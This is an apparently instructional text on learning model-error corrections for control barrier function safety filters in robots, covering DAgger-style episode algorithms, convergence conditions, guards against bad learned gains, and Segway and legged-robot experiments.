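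Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on a real drone in 2026. They trained the network on landings over flat ground, then tested it over flat ground and beside a sloping surface that was not in the training data. Their observer kept running during the tests and corrected part of the network's error. The table gives the average error in final height.

| Lipschitz limit L | Flat ground (cm) | Beside the slope (cm) |
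|---|---|---|
| Observer only, no network | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 2.59 |

At L = 1, the network improved landings in familiar conditions and worsened them in unfamiliar ones. In every setting with an average above 1 cm, individual landings had a standard deviation of about 2 cm, so the exact ranking is uncertain. A safety filter usually has no observer to correct the network, which is a reason to choose a lower limit than the one that best fits familiar data.

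The best limit also depends on units. Zhang and colleagues rescale inputs and labels to have a standard deviation of 1, so their values of L do not apply directly to a network that works in metres and seconds. In the split form, b̂ and â need separate limits, because the control input multiplies any change in â. The limit bounds only the slope of the network. To bound the remaining error, the designer must also know how fast the true residual can change and how accurate the fit is at the data points.

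### Testing on whole runs

Holding out a random fifth of the samples, the usual way to test a network, fails for robot logs because neighbouring samples are nearly identical. At 1,000 samples a second, the wall robot moves about 1 mm between samples. A random split leaves 96 per cent of the test samples with at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Smoothing makes this worse because neighbouring labels then share noise, and a network that reproduces this noise scores well on both sets.

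Setting aside whole runs avoids this. With ten runs, for example, one can train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating until each run has been the test run once. Zhang and colleagues split their data 80/20, which gives an independent test only if all the data from each flight goes to the same side of the split. Pan and colleagues retrain during flight. They estimate each network's error from samples recorded after its training data, and discard those samples when a new network takes over.

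The designer should compare the test error with two reference values. The first is the error from predicting zero everywhere, which the network must beat to be useful. The second is the error due to label noise. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.07 m/s, even a perfect network shows a mean absolute error of about 0.056 m/s. The designer should also look separately at states near the edge of the safe set where the network predicts a higher ḣ than the robot achieved, because these errors matter most for safety and the average hides them.

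The corrected prediction of ḣ can also be checked without differentiation, by integrating it over half a second of a test run and comparing the result with the measured change in h. With readings accurate to 1 mm, this gives the average remaining error over that half second to within about 3 mm/s.

The result may also depend on the random numbers used to start training. In their earlier Lyapunov experiments, Taylor and colleagues repeated the sequence of 20 runs ten times and found that the outcome varied little. On hardware, training several networks on the same log takes less robot time than repeating the runs. Where the networks' outputs differ, the data do not determine the correct output.

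Some faults leave recognisable patterns in the remaining error or in the robot's behaviour:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training error below the label noise | The network reproduces noise | A smaller network or a lower L |
| Low training error, poor control | Wrong split between a and b, or states missing from the log | More varied commands, or the merged form |
| Remaining error drifts with time | A falling battery voltage, warming joints or changing wind | Add the quantity as an input, or refit on recent data |
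| Remaining error varies with the input | Wrong or missing input effect | The split form, if the commands vary enough |
| Remaining error varies with the input's rate of change | Delay | Shift the inputs in time |
| Chattering commands | A steep network amplifies sensor noise | A lower L, or better state estimates |

The length of a delay can be estimated from its pattern. In the wall example, a drive lag of τ seconds adds −0.8τ times the command's rate of change to the label. If a plot of the remaining error against that rate has a slope of −0.04, the lag is about 50 ms.

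Chattering appears only when the network runs inside the filter. Near the wall, the filter with a merged-form correction commands u = −2x − δ̂(x). A 1 mm error in x changes the first term by 2 mm/s and, with L = 0.4, the second by at most 0.4 mm/s. A network that reproduced the 0.71 m/s noise of unsmoothed labels could change the command by a large fraction of a metre per second from one sample to the next.

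## Running the episodes and checking that they converge

A network can pass every test on the logs and still fail once it is part of the filter, because the filter's new commands take the robot to states that the logs do not cover. The method therefore runs the robot and fits the network again in each of several episodes.

### Why one batch of data is not enough

Distribution shift, also called covariate shift, is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. In the wall example, one merged-form update raises the command at the wall from zero to 0.3 m/s, and the first log has no 0.3 m/s command at that position. On a robot with more state variables, the states change too. For example, a Segway that starts correcting its lean earlier passes through different combinations of tilt and tilt rate.

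Some of the network's errors also stop the robot from collecting the data that would correct them. If the network predicts too low an ḣ in a region without data, the filter keeps the robot out of that region. If it predicts too high an ḣ, the filter passes the desired command and the robot enters the region unprotected. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar effect in controllers computed from learned models. The model may underestimate the cost of states where data are scarce, and the optimised controller then tends to steer towards them.

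It is rarely possible to collect data in advance for every combination of state and input. Sampling ten values for each of a Segway's four state variables and its one input gives 100,000 combinations. Doing the same for AMBER-3M, which has ten state variables and four inputs, gives 10¹⁴.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied distribution shift in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the program errs with probability p per step in states that the expert visits. Over T steps it can make up to T²p mistakes, because one mistake may lead to states that the expert never visited, where it makes more. With p = 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, the program can make up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if it stayed in states that the expert visits.

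Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. Run the system with a mixture of expert and policy. The expert usually makes every choice in the first round, and its share then falls towards zero.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state visited.
4. Add these states and actions to the dataset.
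5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then return the policy that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Training on more laps driven by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and gave no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger running one lap per round, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds.

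No expert knows the right command for a robot with an uncertain model, so Taylor and colleagues kept DAgger's cycle but replaced the expert's answer with a measurement of the ḣ that the robot actually achieved. The measurement is less informative than an expert's answer because it shows what one command did, but not which command would have been right.

DAgger can pool the data from all its rounds because the expert gives the same answer for a given state no matter which policy reached it. Barrier data have this property in the split form but not in the merged form, so the two barrier algorithms treat old data differently.

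### DaCBarF: split form, all data

Taylor and colleagues call their algorithm DaCBarF, for Dataset Aggregation for Control Barrier Functions. Besides the barrier function and the nominal model, it needs an original controller k₀, a set of starting states, a number of episodes T, and trust weights w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w_T between 0 and 1. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. For each episode j from 1 to T, choose a starting state.
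3. Run the robot with the controller k_{j−1} and record the log D_j.
4. Add D_j to D.
5. Fit â and b̂ to all of D.
6. Set the corrected prediction to the nominal prediction plus b̂(x) + â(x)·u.
7. Build a safety filter from the corrected prediction. If its output is k_new, set k_j = (1 − w_j)·k₀ + w_j·k_new.

The trust weights limit how far one bad fit can change the robot's behaviour. In the wall example, the pair with a = −1.5 fits the first log perfectly but sends the robot through the wall at 1.9 m/s. With a weight of 0.1, the command at the wall is −0.2 m/s and the robot crosses at 0.46 m/s, compared with 0.3 m/s without correction.

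A low weight also reduces the benefit of a good fit. If the network has learned the true a and b, the robot's velocity at the wall is −0.3(1 − w). The robot settles 8.3 cm past the wall with w = 0.5 and 1.5 cm past it with w = 0.9. The last weight must therefore be 1 for the correction to take full effect.

On the simulated Segway, Taylor and colleagues ran ten episodes from varied starting states, using the uncorrected filter as k₀ and increasing the weights linearly. In their earlier Lyapunov experiments, they raised the weights from 0.01 to 0.99 along an S-shaped curve over 20 episodes, and the first few controllers behaved almost exactly like the original one. On the physical Segway, they made three runs without any learned correction, then fitted the networks once and used them with a weight of 1 to make the change in behaviour easy to see. Because this hardware experiment used a single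 batch, it did not test the repeated part of the algorithm.

### Projected Disturbance Learning: merged form, newest data

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues call their algorithm for AMBER-3M Projected Disturbance Learning. Each episode has four steps:

1. Run the robot from a fixed starting state with the controller k_{j−1} and record the log D_j.
2. Fit δ̂ to D_j alone, using the measured ḣ minus the original nominal prediction as the label.
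3. Set the corrected prediction to the nominal prediction plus δ̂(x).
4. Build the next filter, k_j, from the corrected prediction.

It has no trust weights and keeps no earlier data. Each δ̂ replaces the previous one because the labels measure the whole residual, so adding the new δ̂ to the old one would count the same error twice. In the wall example, the command at the wall after two such updates would be 0.66 m/s instead of the required 0.375 m/s, and the excess would grow with every episode.

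The table shows the correct procedure applied to the wall example, where the wall is again a line on the floor. Every fit is assumed to be exact, including just beyond the wall.

| Updates | Learned residual δ̂ | Command near the wall | True velocity | Settles past the wall (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2x | −1.6x − 0.3 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 0.4x − 0.3 | −2.4x + 0.3 | −1.92x − 0.06 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.48x − 0.36 | −2.48x + 0.36 | −1.984x − 0.012 | 0.6 |
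| Limit | 0.5x − 0.375 | −2.5x + 0.375 | −2x | 0 |

Pooling the logs would mix conflicting labels, such as −0.3 m/s at the wall from the first log and −0.36 m/s from the second. A network fitted to both by least squares learns their average, −0.33 m/s, which is correct for neither controller. The next filter then lets the robot cross the wall at 3.6 cm/s, three times as fast as with the newest log alone.

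### When the merged form converges

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues left the convergence of their algorithm to future work. For a robot with one input and one barrier, as in the wall example, a short derivation gives the condition for convergence.

Let g be the true input gain, the change in ḣ per unit of input, and let ĝ be the gain in the nominal model. At a state where the filter is active, it holds the corrected prediction at exactly −α(h). Let ε_j be the error remaining at that state after j updates.

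- The next fit absorbs the remaining error, so the learned residual changes by ε_j.
- To hold the corrected prediction at −α(h), the filter changes the command by −ε_j/ĝ.
- This changes the true residual by (g − ĝ)·(−ε_j/ĝ).

The new network matches the residual from before the command changed, so the whole of this last change is the new remaining error:

ε_{j+1} = (1 − g/ĝ)·ε_j

The error shrinks only if 1 − g/ĝ lies between −1 and 1, which means 0 < g/ĝ < 2. In the wall example g/ĝ is 0.8, so each episode multiplies the error by 0.2. At the wall, the error goes from −0.3 to −0.06 to −0.012 m/s, as in the table.

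Overestimating the input's effect slows convergence but does not prevent it. If the real motor had a tenth of its modelled effect, the factor would be 0.9, and cutting the error tenfold would take 22 episodes. Underestimating the effect is more dangerous because the error grows if g/ĝ is above 2. If g/ĝ is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks but changes sign at each episode. With several inputs and one active barrier, the same formula holds with g/ĝ replaced by the component of the true gain along the modelled gain, divided by the size of the modelled gain.

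Suppose the wall robot's true motion is ẋ = 2.5u − 0.3, so the factor is −1.5. The table gives the true velocity at the wall for both gains, with and without pooling. The values hold for exact labels, least-squares fits and equal amounts of data from each episode.

| Updates | Gain 0.8, newest log (m/s) | Gain 0.8, pooled (m/s) | Gain 2.5, newest log (m/s) | Gain 2.5, pooled (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
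| 0 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| 1 | −0.060 | −0.060 | +0.450 | +0.450 |
| 2 | −0.012 | −0.036 | −0.675 | −0.113 |
| 3 | −0.002 | −0.026 | +1.013 | −0.019 |

Pooling slows convergence at a gain of 0.8 but makes the updates converge at a gain of 2.5. Both effects occur because the n-th pooled fit moves only 1/n of the way towards the newest label, so the steps shrink. A designer can get the same stability more directly by adding a fixed fraction w of the remaining error at each update. Each update then multiplies the error by 1 − w·g/ĝ, which is zero for a gain of 2.5 and w = 0.4.

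The table also assumes that the robot reaches the wall in every episode. At a gain of 2.5, a robot starting two metres from the wall would not. In its first run it travels at 5.3 m/s until the filter becomes active one metre from the wall, so the first network learns a residual of −3.3 m/s for distances beyond one metre. The updated filter then stops the robot 1.59 m from the wall, so the second log has no data closer than that. If the second network extends the trend of that log in a straight line, the next filter passes the full desired speed and the robot hits the wall at 5.3 m/s. Discarding old logs carries this risk even where their labels are out of date. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues propose, also as future work, changing the controller so that the robot stays close to states it has already visited.

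### Two pooled episodes can separate a from b

The contradiction between −0.3 and −0.36 is useful in the split form. The commands behind those labels were 0 and 0.3 m/s, so

b = −0.3 and b + 0.3a = −0.36

which gives a = −0.2 exactly. The corrected filter then commands 0.375 m/s at the wall, and the robot stops there without further episodes. Without noise, two pooled episodes identify both functions wherever the two controllers gave different commands. Here the commands differ by 0.3 − 0.4x close to the wall, which is zero at 0.75 m. The network has to interpolate across that point. More than a metre out, both filters pass the desired speed, so the data cannot separate a from b there, but the filter does not need the correction either.

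If noise can shift each label by up to 0.05 m/s, a could lie anywhere between −0.53 and +0.13. The resulting filter might send the robot through the wall at 5 cm/s or push it away at 13 cm/s. Averaging helps if the label errors are independent. With a standard deviation of 0.07 m/s per label and 100 such labels from each episode near the wall, the standard deviation of a falls to about 0.03. Averaging does not remove an error that all the labels share, such as one caused by a delay.

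Low trust weights make the problem worse by keeping the commands close together. With a weight of 0.1, the second episode's command at the wall is 0.03 m/s, and the same label errors produce an uncertainty of more than 3 in *a*. Cautious early episodes are safer but provide little information about the input's effect. Late episodes also provide little, because a converging controller hardly changes from one run to the next. Deliberately varying the commands avoids both problems if the robot can tolerate it.

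### What no-regret theory guarantees

A fitting procedure has no regret if, as the episodes continue, its average loss approaches or falls below that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Refitting to all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Ross and Bagnell used the no-regret property to analyse system identification, in which an engineer fits a model to data and computes a controller from the model.

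They first bound the result of a single batch. Compared with any reference controller, the extra cost of the learned controller is at most

(control error) + ½(c_new + c_ref)·H·(model error on the training data)

The control error is how far the computed controller falls short of the best one for the model, and H converts model error into cost. For each pair of state and action, take the ratio of how often the new controller visits it to how often it appears in the training data; c_new is the largest of these ratios, and c_ref is the equivalent for the reference controller. Nobody can know c_new in advance, and it can be arbitrarily large, so a model with a small training error can produce a very bad controller.

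In the iterated version, half of each episode's data comes from running the current controller and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations. The engineer refits the model to all the data and computes the next controller. The bound becomes

(average control error) + c_ref·H·(error of the best available model + average regret)

The factor c_new has disappeared, and the average regret tends to zero. Because half the data comes from the current controller, the average model error in the states which that controller visits is at most twice the average error on all the data. The method therefore achieves a small average error under the learner's own distribution of states, under these conditions:

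- Some model of the chosen type fits the pooled data well.
- The fitting procedure has no regret.
- The exploration source covers the states and actions of a good controller.
- Each computed controller is nearly optimal for its model.

The bound on cost applies to the best controller in the sequence, or to one picked at random from the sequence for each run. It applies to the last controller only if the distributions of visited states converge, and Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee that they will.

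Their experiments used a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, and tested both versions with three exploration sources. In the hovering tests, the iterated version learned to hover well with every source, while the batch version did so with only one source in each test. An older iterated method that used expert data only in its first round improved initially but then stopped improving, which they attribute to the lack of exploration after that round.

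The barrier algorithms only partly meet these conditions. DaCBarF pools its data, but it reserves none of that data for exploration, and its loss is not convex in the weights of a neural network. Ten episodes are also few for a result about long-run averages, given that the helicopter experiments used 50 or 100. Projected Disturbance Learning is further from the theory, because it discards old data and its labels change with the controller. Even where the theory applies, the average error can be small while the error at the edge of the safe set is large.

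### The danger of the first runs

The first log has to come from an uncorrected controller, often the filter whose errors make learning necessary. In the wall example, collecting it means crossing the line by almost 19 cm. One precaution is to move the barrier during training. With h = x − 0.2, the uncorrected filter stops the robot 1.25 cm short of the real wall, and the barrier can move back toward the wall in later episodes as the overshoot shrinks. Each move takes the robot a little beyond its earlier data, so the moves should be small.

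The robot must also keep working long enough to produce a useful log. Choi and colleagues call this requirement a primary drawback of their method, which trains by reinforcement learning in simulation (133 episodes of ten walking steps each for the full version). They tested it on a simulated RABBIT whose masses and inertias were 0.7 or 0.5 times those in the nominal model. At 0.7, the nominal controller failed after one step, but training still produced a controller that walked safely for as long as they ran it. At 0.5, the nominal controller failed after 0.06 seconds, or six samples at their training rate, and training failed.

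Halving every mass and inertia also doubles the acceleration that each torque produces, which corresponds to g/ĝ = 2, the limit of convergence for the merged form. That limit does not apply to the method of Choi and colleagues, which learns the split form, and they attribute the failure to how soon the robot fell. The same method worked when the masses and inertias were twice those in the model, so a robot lighter than its model can be harder to start learning on than a heavier one.

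### Measuring convergence

Training error cannot show whether the episodes are converging. In the wall example with a gain of 2.5, every fit has zero training error while the remaining error grows by half each time. The right test is to compare each network with the next run, which uses the filter containing that network, before adding that run's data to the training set. Taylor and colleagues did this in their work on projection-to-state safety. After the last training episode, they ran the Segway once more with the learned filter and calculated the remaining error along that run.

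With the merged form, the engineer can also estimate g/ĝ from the ratio of successive errors at the same state. If the error at the wall goes from −0.3 to −0.06 m/s, the ratio is 0.2, which implies g/ĝ = 0.8. A negative ratio means that the model underestimates the input's effect. If the ratio is below −1, the engineer should stop and raise ĝ or add only part of each correction. A ratio close to 1 means that the motor has much less effect than modelled, or that the network is too limited to fit the residual.

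Errors stop shrinking when they reach the accuracy of the fit. If repeated fits to similar logs differ by 0.01 m/s at the wall, a remaining error of 0.012 m/s is hardly distinguishable from zero, and another episode may make it larger. Both barrier algorithms return their final controller, whereas DAgger returns the one that performs best in validation. It is safer to keep every controller, choose the one with the best measured performance, and run it again to check that its good result was not luck.

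## Putting the learned term into the safety filter

Every episode ends with a new safety filter, which is the old quadratic program with a learned term in its constraint. In the split form, which Taylor and colleagues use, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + b̂(x) + â(x)·u ≥ −α(h)

In the merged form of Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, the objective is the same and the constraint is

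∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + δ̂(x) ≥ −α(h)

### The formula for one constraint

Both constraints have the shape v + w·u ≥ 0. The gain w collects everything that multiplies the input, and v collects the rest.

| Form | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| Split | ∇h·f̂ + b̂ + α(h) | ∇h·ĝ + â |
| Merged | ∇h·f̂ + δ̂ + α(h) | ∇h·ĝ |

With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution is

u = u_des + max(0, −(v + w·u_des)) · w/‖w‖²

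The max term is the shortfall, the amount by which the desired input misses the constraint. In the wall example with the true a and b, v = 2x − 0.3 and w = 0.8. At the wall, the desired input of −2 m/s falls short by 1.9 m/s, so the filter adds 1.9/0.8 = 2.375 m/s and commands 0.375 m/s.

The constraint divides the possible commands into allowed and forbidden ones. The merged form can only shift the boundary between them, because w stays at its nominal value. The split form can also rotate the boundary and change how much input the filter adds for a given shortfall.

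Suppose a robot has two motors. In the model, each raises ḣ by 1 per unit of input, but in reality the second has only half that effect. To make up a shortfall of 1 in ḣ, an accurate split-form filter adds 0.8 to the first motor's input and 0.4 to the second's. The merged form adds equal amounts to both, and after enough episodes that amount is 0.67. This also makes up the shortfall, but it takes about 5 per cent more effort, measured by the length of the input vector.

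### When the learned gain is wrong

The formula divides by the size of w, so a small learned gain produces a large command. The table shows the split-form filter at the wall for several values of â, whose true value is −0.2, with b̂ correct at −0.3.

| Learned â | Gain 1 + â | Constraint on u (m/s) | Command (m/s) | True velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | u ≥ 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
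| −0.5 | 0.5 | u ≥ 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
| −0.95 | 0.05 | u ≥ 6 | 6 | +4.5 |
| −1 | 0 | impossible | none | – |
| −1.05 | −0.05 | u ≤ −6 | −6 | −5.1 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | u ≤ −0.6 | −2 | −1.9 |

When the network outputs −0.95, the filter sends the robot away from the wall at high speed. At −1.05 the gain has the wrong sign, and the filter drives the robot into the wall at 5.1 m/s, far faster than the ordinary controller's desired velocity of −2 m/s. The larger error of −1.5 does less damage, because the filter then only lets that desired velocity through. If the output varies between −0.95 and −1.05 from one state to the next, the command jumps by 12 m/s.

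With several inputs, each correction lowers h if the angle between the learned gain and the true gain is more than 90 degrees. This can happen even when some components of the learned gain have the correct sign.

The merged form avoids sign flips, but it too can fail where the nominal gain is zero. On the Segway's elliptical barrier, the nominal gain and the true residual are both zero whenever the tilt rate is zero. If the network outputs −0.01 for the residual at such a state on the edge of the safe set, no voltage can satisfy the constraint. In the split form, a small nonzero â at the same state would wrongly imply that the motor can affect ḣ. Training the network on the error in tilt acceleration and multiplying its output by −c·θ̇ removes both problems.

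### Guards against bad corrections

Trust weights dilute a bad correction in early episodes, but they usually end near 1, so the final filter needs protection of its own.

The most direct guard is a lower limit on the learned gain, set as a fraction of the nominal gain. With a limit of 0.3 in the wall example, learned values of −0.95 and −1.05 both produce a command of 1 m/s, and the robot backs away at 0.5 m/s. The limit has to reflect what could plausibly go wrong with the motor. If the real drive delivered only 10 per cent of the commanded speed, a filter with this limit would command too low a speed.

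Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, derive a test that uses the uncertainty of the estimate instead of a fixed limit. They fit the residual with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives an error estimate with each prediction. For a single input, the test checks whether the learned gain is larger than the bound on its error. If it is, some value of that input satisfies the constraint even in the worst case, provided the input has no limits. The computer can run this test before each optimisation. A neural network gives no such error estimate by itself, and disagreement between several trained networks is only a rough substitute.

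The filter can catch reversed gains by enforcing the original nominal constraint as well as the corrected one. Learning can then only make the filter stricter. At the wall, the nominal constraint requires u ≥ 0. With â = −1.05, the corrected one requires u ≤ −6, so the program has no solution and the solver reports an error instead of sending the robot into the wall. The drawback is that the filter ignores residuals that would loosen the constraint. In the wall example, it starts braking 1 m from the wall instead of 0.95 m. With several inputs, a very large command may still satisfy two nearly opposite constraints, so this check also needs a limit on the command.

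The designer should also cap the learned term. If a slope or a weak drive could plausibly change ḣ by at most 0.5 m/s, a network output of −5 m/s is an extrapolation error, and the filter should not act on it in full.

The software should log the constraint's predicted slack, v + w·u, for the command actually sent. After the run, the engineer can subtract it from the measured slack, ḣ + α(h), to get the remaining error. When the filter is intervening, the predicted slack is zero, so a negative measured slack shows how far the robot broke the barrier condition. A negative predicted slack means the solver failed or something downstream, such as a motor limit, changed the command.

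### Why optimistic errors count in full

An optimistic error, meaning a prediction of ḣ that is too high, is usually harmless far from the wall. Two metres out, the desired command leaves about 2 m/s of slack, which absorbs any likely error. Once the filter intervenes, it chooses the command closest to the desired one that satisfies the estimated constraint, and that command has no slack. Errors in the estimate then make the robot less safe, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. With an optimistic error of 0.05 m/s at the wall, the robot crosses it at 0.05 m/s.

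In the split form, the filter's choice among inputs makes this worse. The filter adds input in proportion to the learned gains, so it relies most on the motors whose effect the network overestimates. Suppose four motors each raise ḣ by 1 per unit of input, and the network's estimate for each is wrong by 0.5, up or down with equal probability. When the filter tries to raise ḣ by 1, the actual rise is too small in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of errors, exact in four and too large in one. On average it is about 10 per cent short, even though the errors in the gains average to zero. Testing prediction error on commands chosen in some other way would not reveal this bias.

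### Adding a margin

A margin m makes the constraint stricter by requiring the corrected prediction to be at least −α(h) + m. If the learned residual is exact, the wall robot stops m/2 metres short, which is 5 cm for a margin of 0.1 m/s. Learning reduces the margin needed from 0.375 m/s for the uncorrected filter to 0.075 m/s after one merged-form update.

A constant margin does not account for errors in the gain, because their effect grows with the command. If the gain in the wall example could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, the filter must use 0.6 when commanding the robot away from the wall. It then commands 0.5 m/s at the wall, and the robot settles 3.75 cm short of it. With several inputs, a margin that grows with the command often turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex but slower to solve. Castañeda and colleagues needed 7.4 milliseconds on average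 to solve one on a laptop, whereas the filter on AMBER-3M has one millisecond. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (2022) rewrites the worst case as linear constraints when the uncertainty lies in a set of model parameters, which avoids the slower program.

The safe set can also include a margin. *ORN-CBF* (2025) tested this on a ground robot with a learned barrier function. Model error and sensor noise sometimes pushed h slightly below zero, but a small buffer zone prevented collisions.

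Pan and colleagues measured in simulation how far safety margins keep a robot from the boundary of a forbidden region. Their robot tried to follow a circle of radius 2 m inside a forbidden sphere of radius 3 m, so a filter without excess caution would keep it on the sphere's surface. They compared an approximate margin around the learned model, computed from finite differences, with a wider one they derived from smoothness assumptions. The table gives the average distance from the surface after the first 20 seconds, under a disturbance pulling towards the centre and under one that alternated between pulling and pushing.

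| Filter | Steady pull (m) | Alternating (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learning | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| Learned online, approximate margin | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Learned online, derived margin | 1.09 | 2.71 |

None of these filters let the robot enter the sphere. Under the alternating disturbance, the derived margin kept the robot further away than the filter without learning did, which cancelled the benefit of the learned model. In these simulations, Pan and colleagues aimed for margins that covered the true disturbance only 60 per cent of the time, because wider margins were too cautious at the start. On the physical quadrotor, they raised the target to 90 per cent to prevent collisions. Later sections cover principled ways to choose the margin's size.

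### When the barrier is not valid for the real robot

The method assumes that a barrier h valid for the nominal model is also valid for the real robot. Taylor and colleagues equate this with h having the same relative degree for both. In their later work on uncertain actuation, they also assume that the input has no limits.

Without input limits, the assumption is mild. A large enough input satisfies the condition wherever the true gain is nonzero, so the condition can fail only at states where the gain is zero. The Segway's ellipse satisfies the assumption for any mass, because ḣ is zero when the tilt rate is zero, and this satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set.

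Input limits can leave the corrected program without a solution. If the wall robot can reverse at no more than 0.3 m/s, the barrier is still valid for the nominal model, which needs no reverse speed at the wall, but the real robot needs 0.375 m/s there. Within 3 cm of the wall, the corrected program has no solution, and even at full reverse the robot drifts towards the wall at 6 cm/s. The uncorrected program always has a solution, so its solver would not flag the problem.

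No barrier function can hold this robot on a slope too steep for its drive. In other cases, changing the barrier restores safety. One example is the force-driven cart with true motion ẍ = 0.8u − 0.3, where u is limited to 1 m/s² in either direction. In the model, the cart can brake at 1 m/s², but the real cart manages only 0.5 m/s², so from 1 m/s it needs 1 m to stop instead of 0.5 m. If v is the speed towards the wall, the barrier h = x − v²/2 is valid for the model, but its safe set includes states from which the real cart must crash. Replacing it with h = x − v² excludes those states.

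Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) learn such a change from data, together with the model error. They start from a cautious hand-made barrier and train a network to correct it, with penalties for giving h the wrong sign at known safe or unsafe states and for breaking the barrier condition. They tested the method on three simulated systems, including a two-link arm whose links were 25 per cent longer than in the model. The arm stayed clear of a wall when both the barrier and the model were corrected, but went through it when the barrier was learned in the same way and the model was left uncorrected. The method needs examples of unsafe states, which are hard to collect on hardware. Learning the barrier also adds a source of error. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that an error in the barrier's gradient passes directly into the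 applied input.

### Several constraints and programs without a solution

Constraints that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. If the wall robot is in a corridor with 30 cm of room to move and one barrier for each wall, the two conditions together allow a range of velocities 0.6 m/s wide at every position. The uncorrected filter's margin of 0.375 m/s on each side removes 0.75 m/s, so no command is left. Pessimistic errors in two separately trained networks narrow the range in the same way. In this corridor the two residuals are exact opposites, so one network can serve both walls, and its errors shift the range without narrowing it.

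AMBER-3M has a similar pair of constraints, which keep its swinging foot between two limits that move closer together during the step. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues assumed that the program would always have a solution, and never saw it fail in simulation or on the robot. Choi and colleagues added a torque limit of 200 newton-metres to their five constraints. They note that nothing guarantees a solution in general, but their program had one far more often after learning.

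When a program is infeasible, the solver returns an error status and no valid command. Software that doesn't check the status may repeat the previous command or send the solver's unfinished result. A command that climbs towards its limit while the slack stays at zero is an early warning of infeasibility. Castañeda and colleagues stopped each training run when the program became infeasible. In their simulation, a car with twice its modelled mass followed another car, and each stop came before the car became unsafe. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the program stayed feasible for the whole run. A walking robot cannot simply stop mid-step, so it needs a tested fallback controller.

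A common fallback is to let the filter break the barrier constraint by an amount s and add a penalty ½ρs² to the objective. Without input limits, the program then always has a solution, but the filter also breaks the constraint slightly when it does not have to. With the true a and b, the wall robot crosses the wall at 3 cm/s when ρ = 100 and at 0.3 mm/s when ρ = 10,000. Input limits can still force a large violation, so s belongs in the log too.

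In *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2023) try to keep the robot away from states where the program has no solution. They sample states, learn a boundary between feasible and infeasible ones, and enforce that boundary with another barrier function. Because the learned boundary may be wrong, they refine it through repeated training.

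## What the experiments on Segways and legged robots found

Researchers first tested learned barrier residuals on a Segway in 2019, then on two-legged robots in 2020 and 2021. In each study, the learned correction reduced or removed the safety violations that occurred with the uncorrected filter. Most comparisons use one plotted run per controller, so they show that the method can work on these machines but not how reliably.

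### The first Segway tests (2019)

In simulation, parameter errors of up to 15 per cent caused the Segway to leave its safe ellipse twice before learning. After ten episodes of learning, it stayed inside for the whole plotted run. Taylor and colleagues do not compare the ten successive controllers, so it is unclear whether fewer episodes would have been enough.

The physical test used a modified Ninebot Segway that had to follow a set velocity profile. Its barrier was simpler than the ellipse:

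h = ½(1 − c·θ̇²)

This limits only the tilt rate, so a Segway that toppled slowly would satisfy it all the way to the ground. The filter controlled how fast the machine tipped and left balance to the ordinary controller. This choice also makes filtering easier, because the tilt rate is never zero at the edge of this safe set and the motor can therefore always influence h there. The ellipse has edge points where the motor cannot influence h.

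With the uncorrected filter, h fell below zero about three seconds into the plotted run. After the single batch update from three training runs, h stayed above zero.

The training runs followed the same velocity profile that had caused the violation, so the test shows that the networks could correct a motion much like the one they were trained on. A different profile would have been a harder test because it would have taken the Segway through other combinations of tilt, speed and voltage.

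### How much of the error the networks predicted (2020)

In a follow-up, Taylor and colleagues measured both the error and its effect on h. During the final run with the corrected filter, the largest remaining error was smaller than the largest barrier residual, both in simulation and on the physical machine.

The simulation was more realistic than the 2019 one because it included input delay, sensor noise and state estimation. The Segway had to stay within one metre of its starting point. No simple formula describes the states from which a balancing machine can still stop in time, so the filter calculated its barrier numerically. At each time step, the filter simulated the Segway forward under a backup controller and obtained the gradient of h from the sensitivity of that simulated motion to the current state. The physical Segway used the ellipse, and its desired tilt trajectory would have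 quickly tipped it over without the filter.

If the forward simulation used for the numerical barrier relies on the nominal model, model error affects both h and ḣ, but the learned residual corrects only ḣ. For example, if a real Segway stops more slowly than its model, it may already be unable to stop in time at a state where h is still positive. The force-driven cart has the same problem when its barrier assumes too much braking power.

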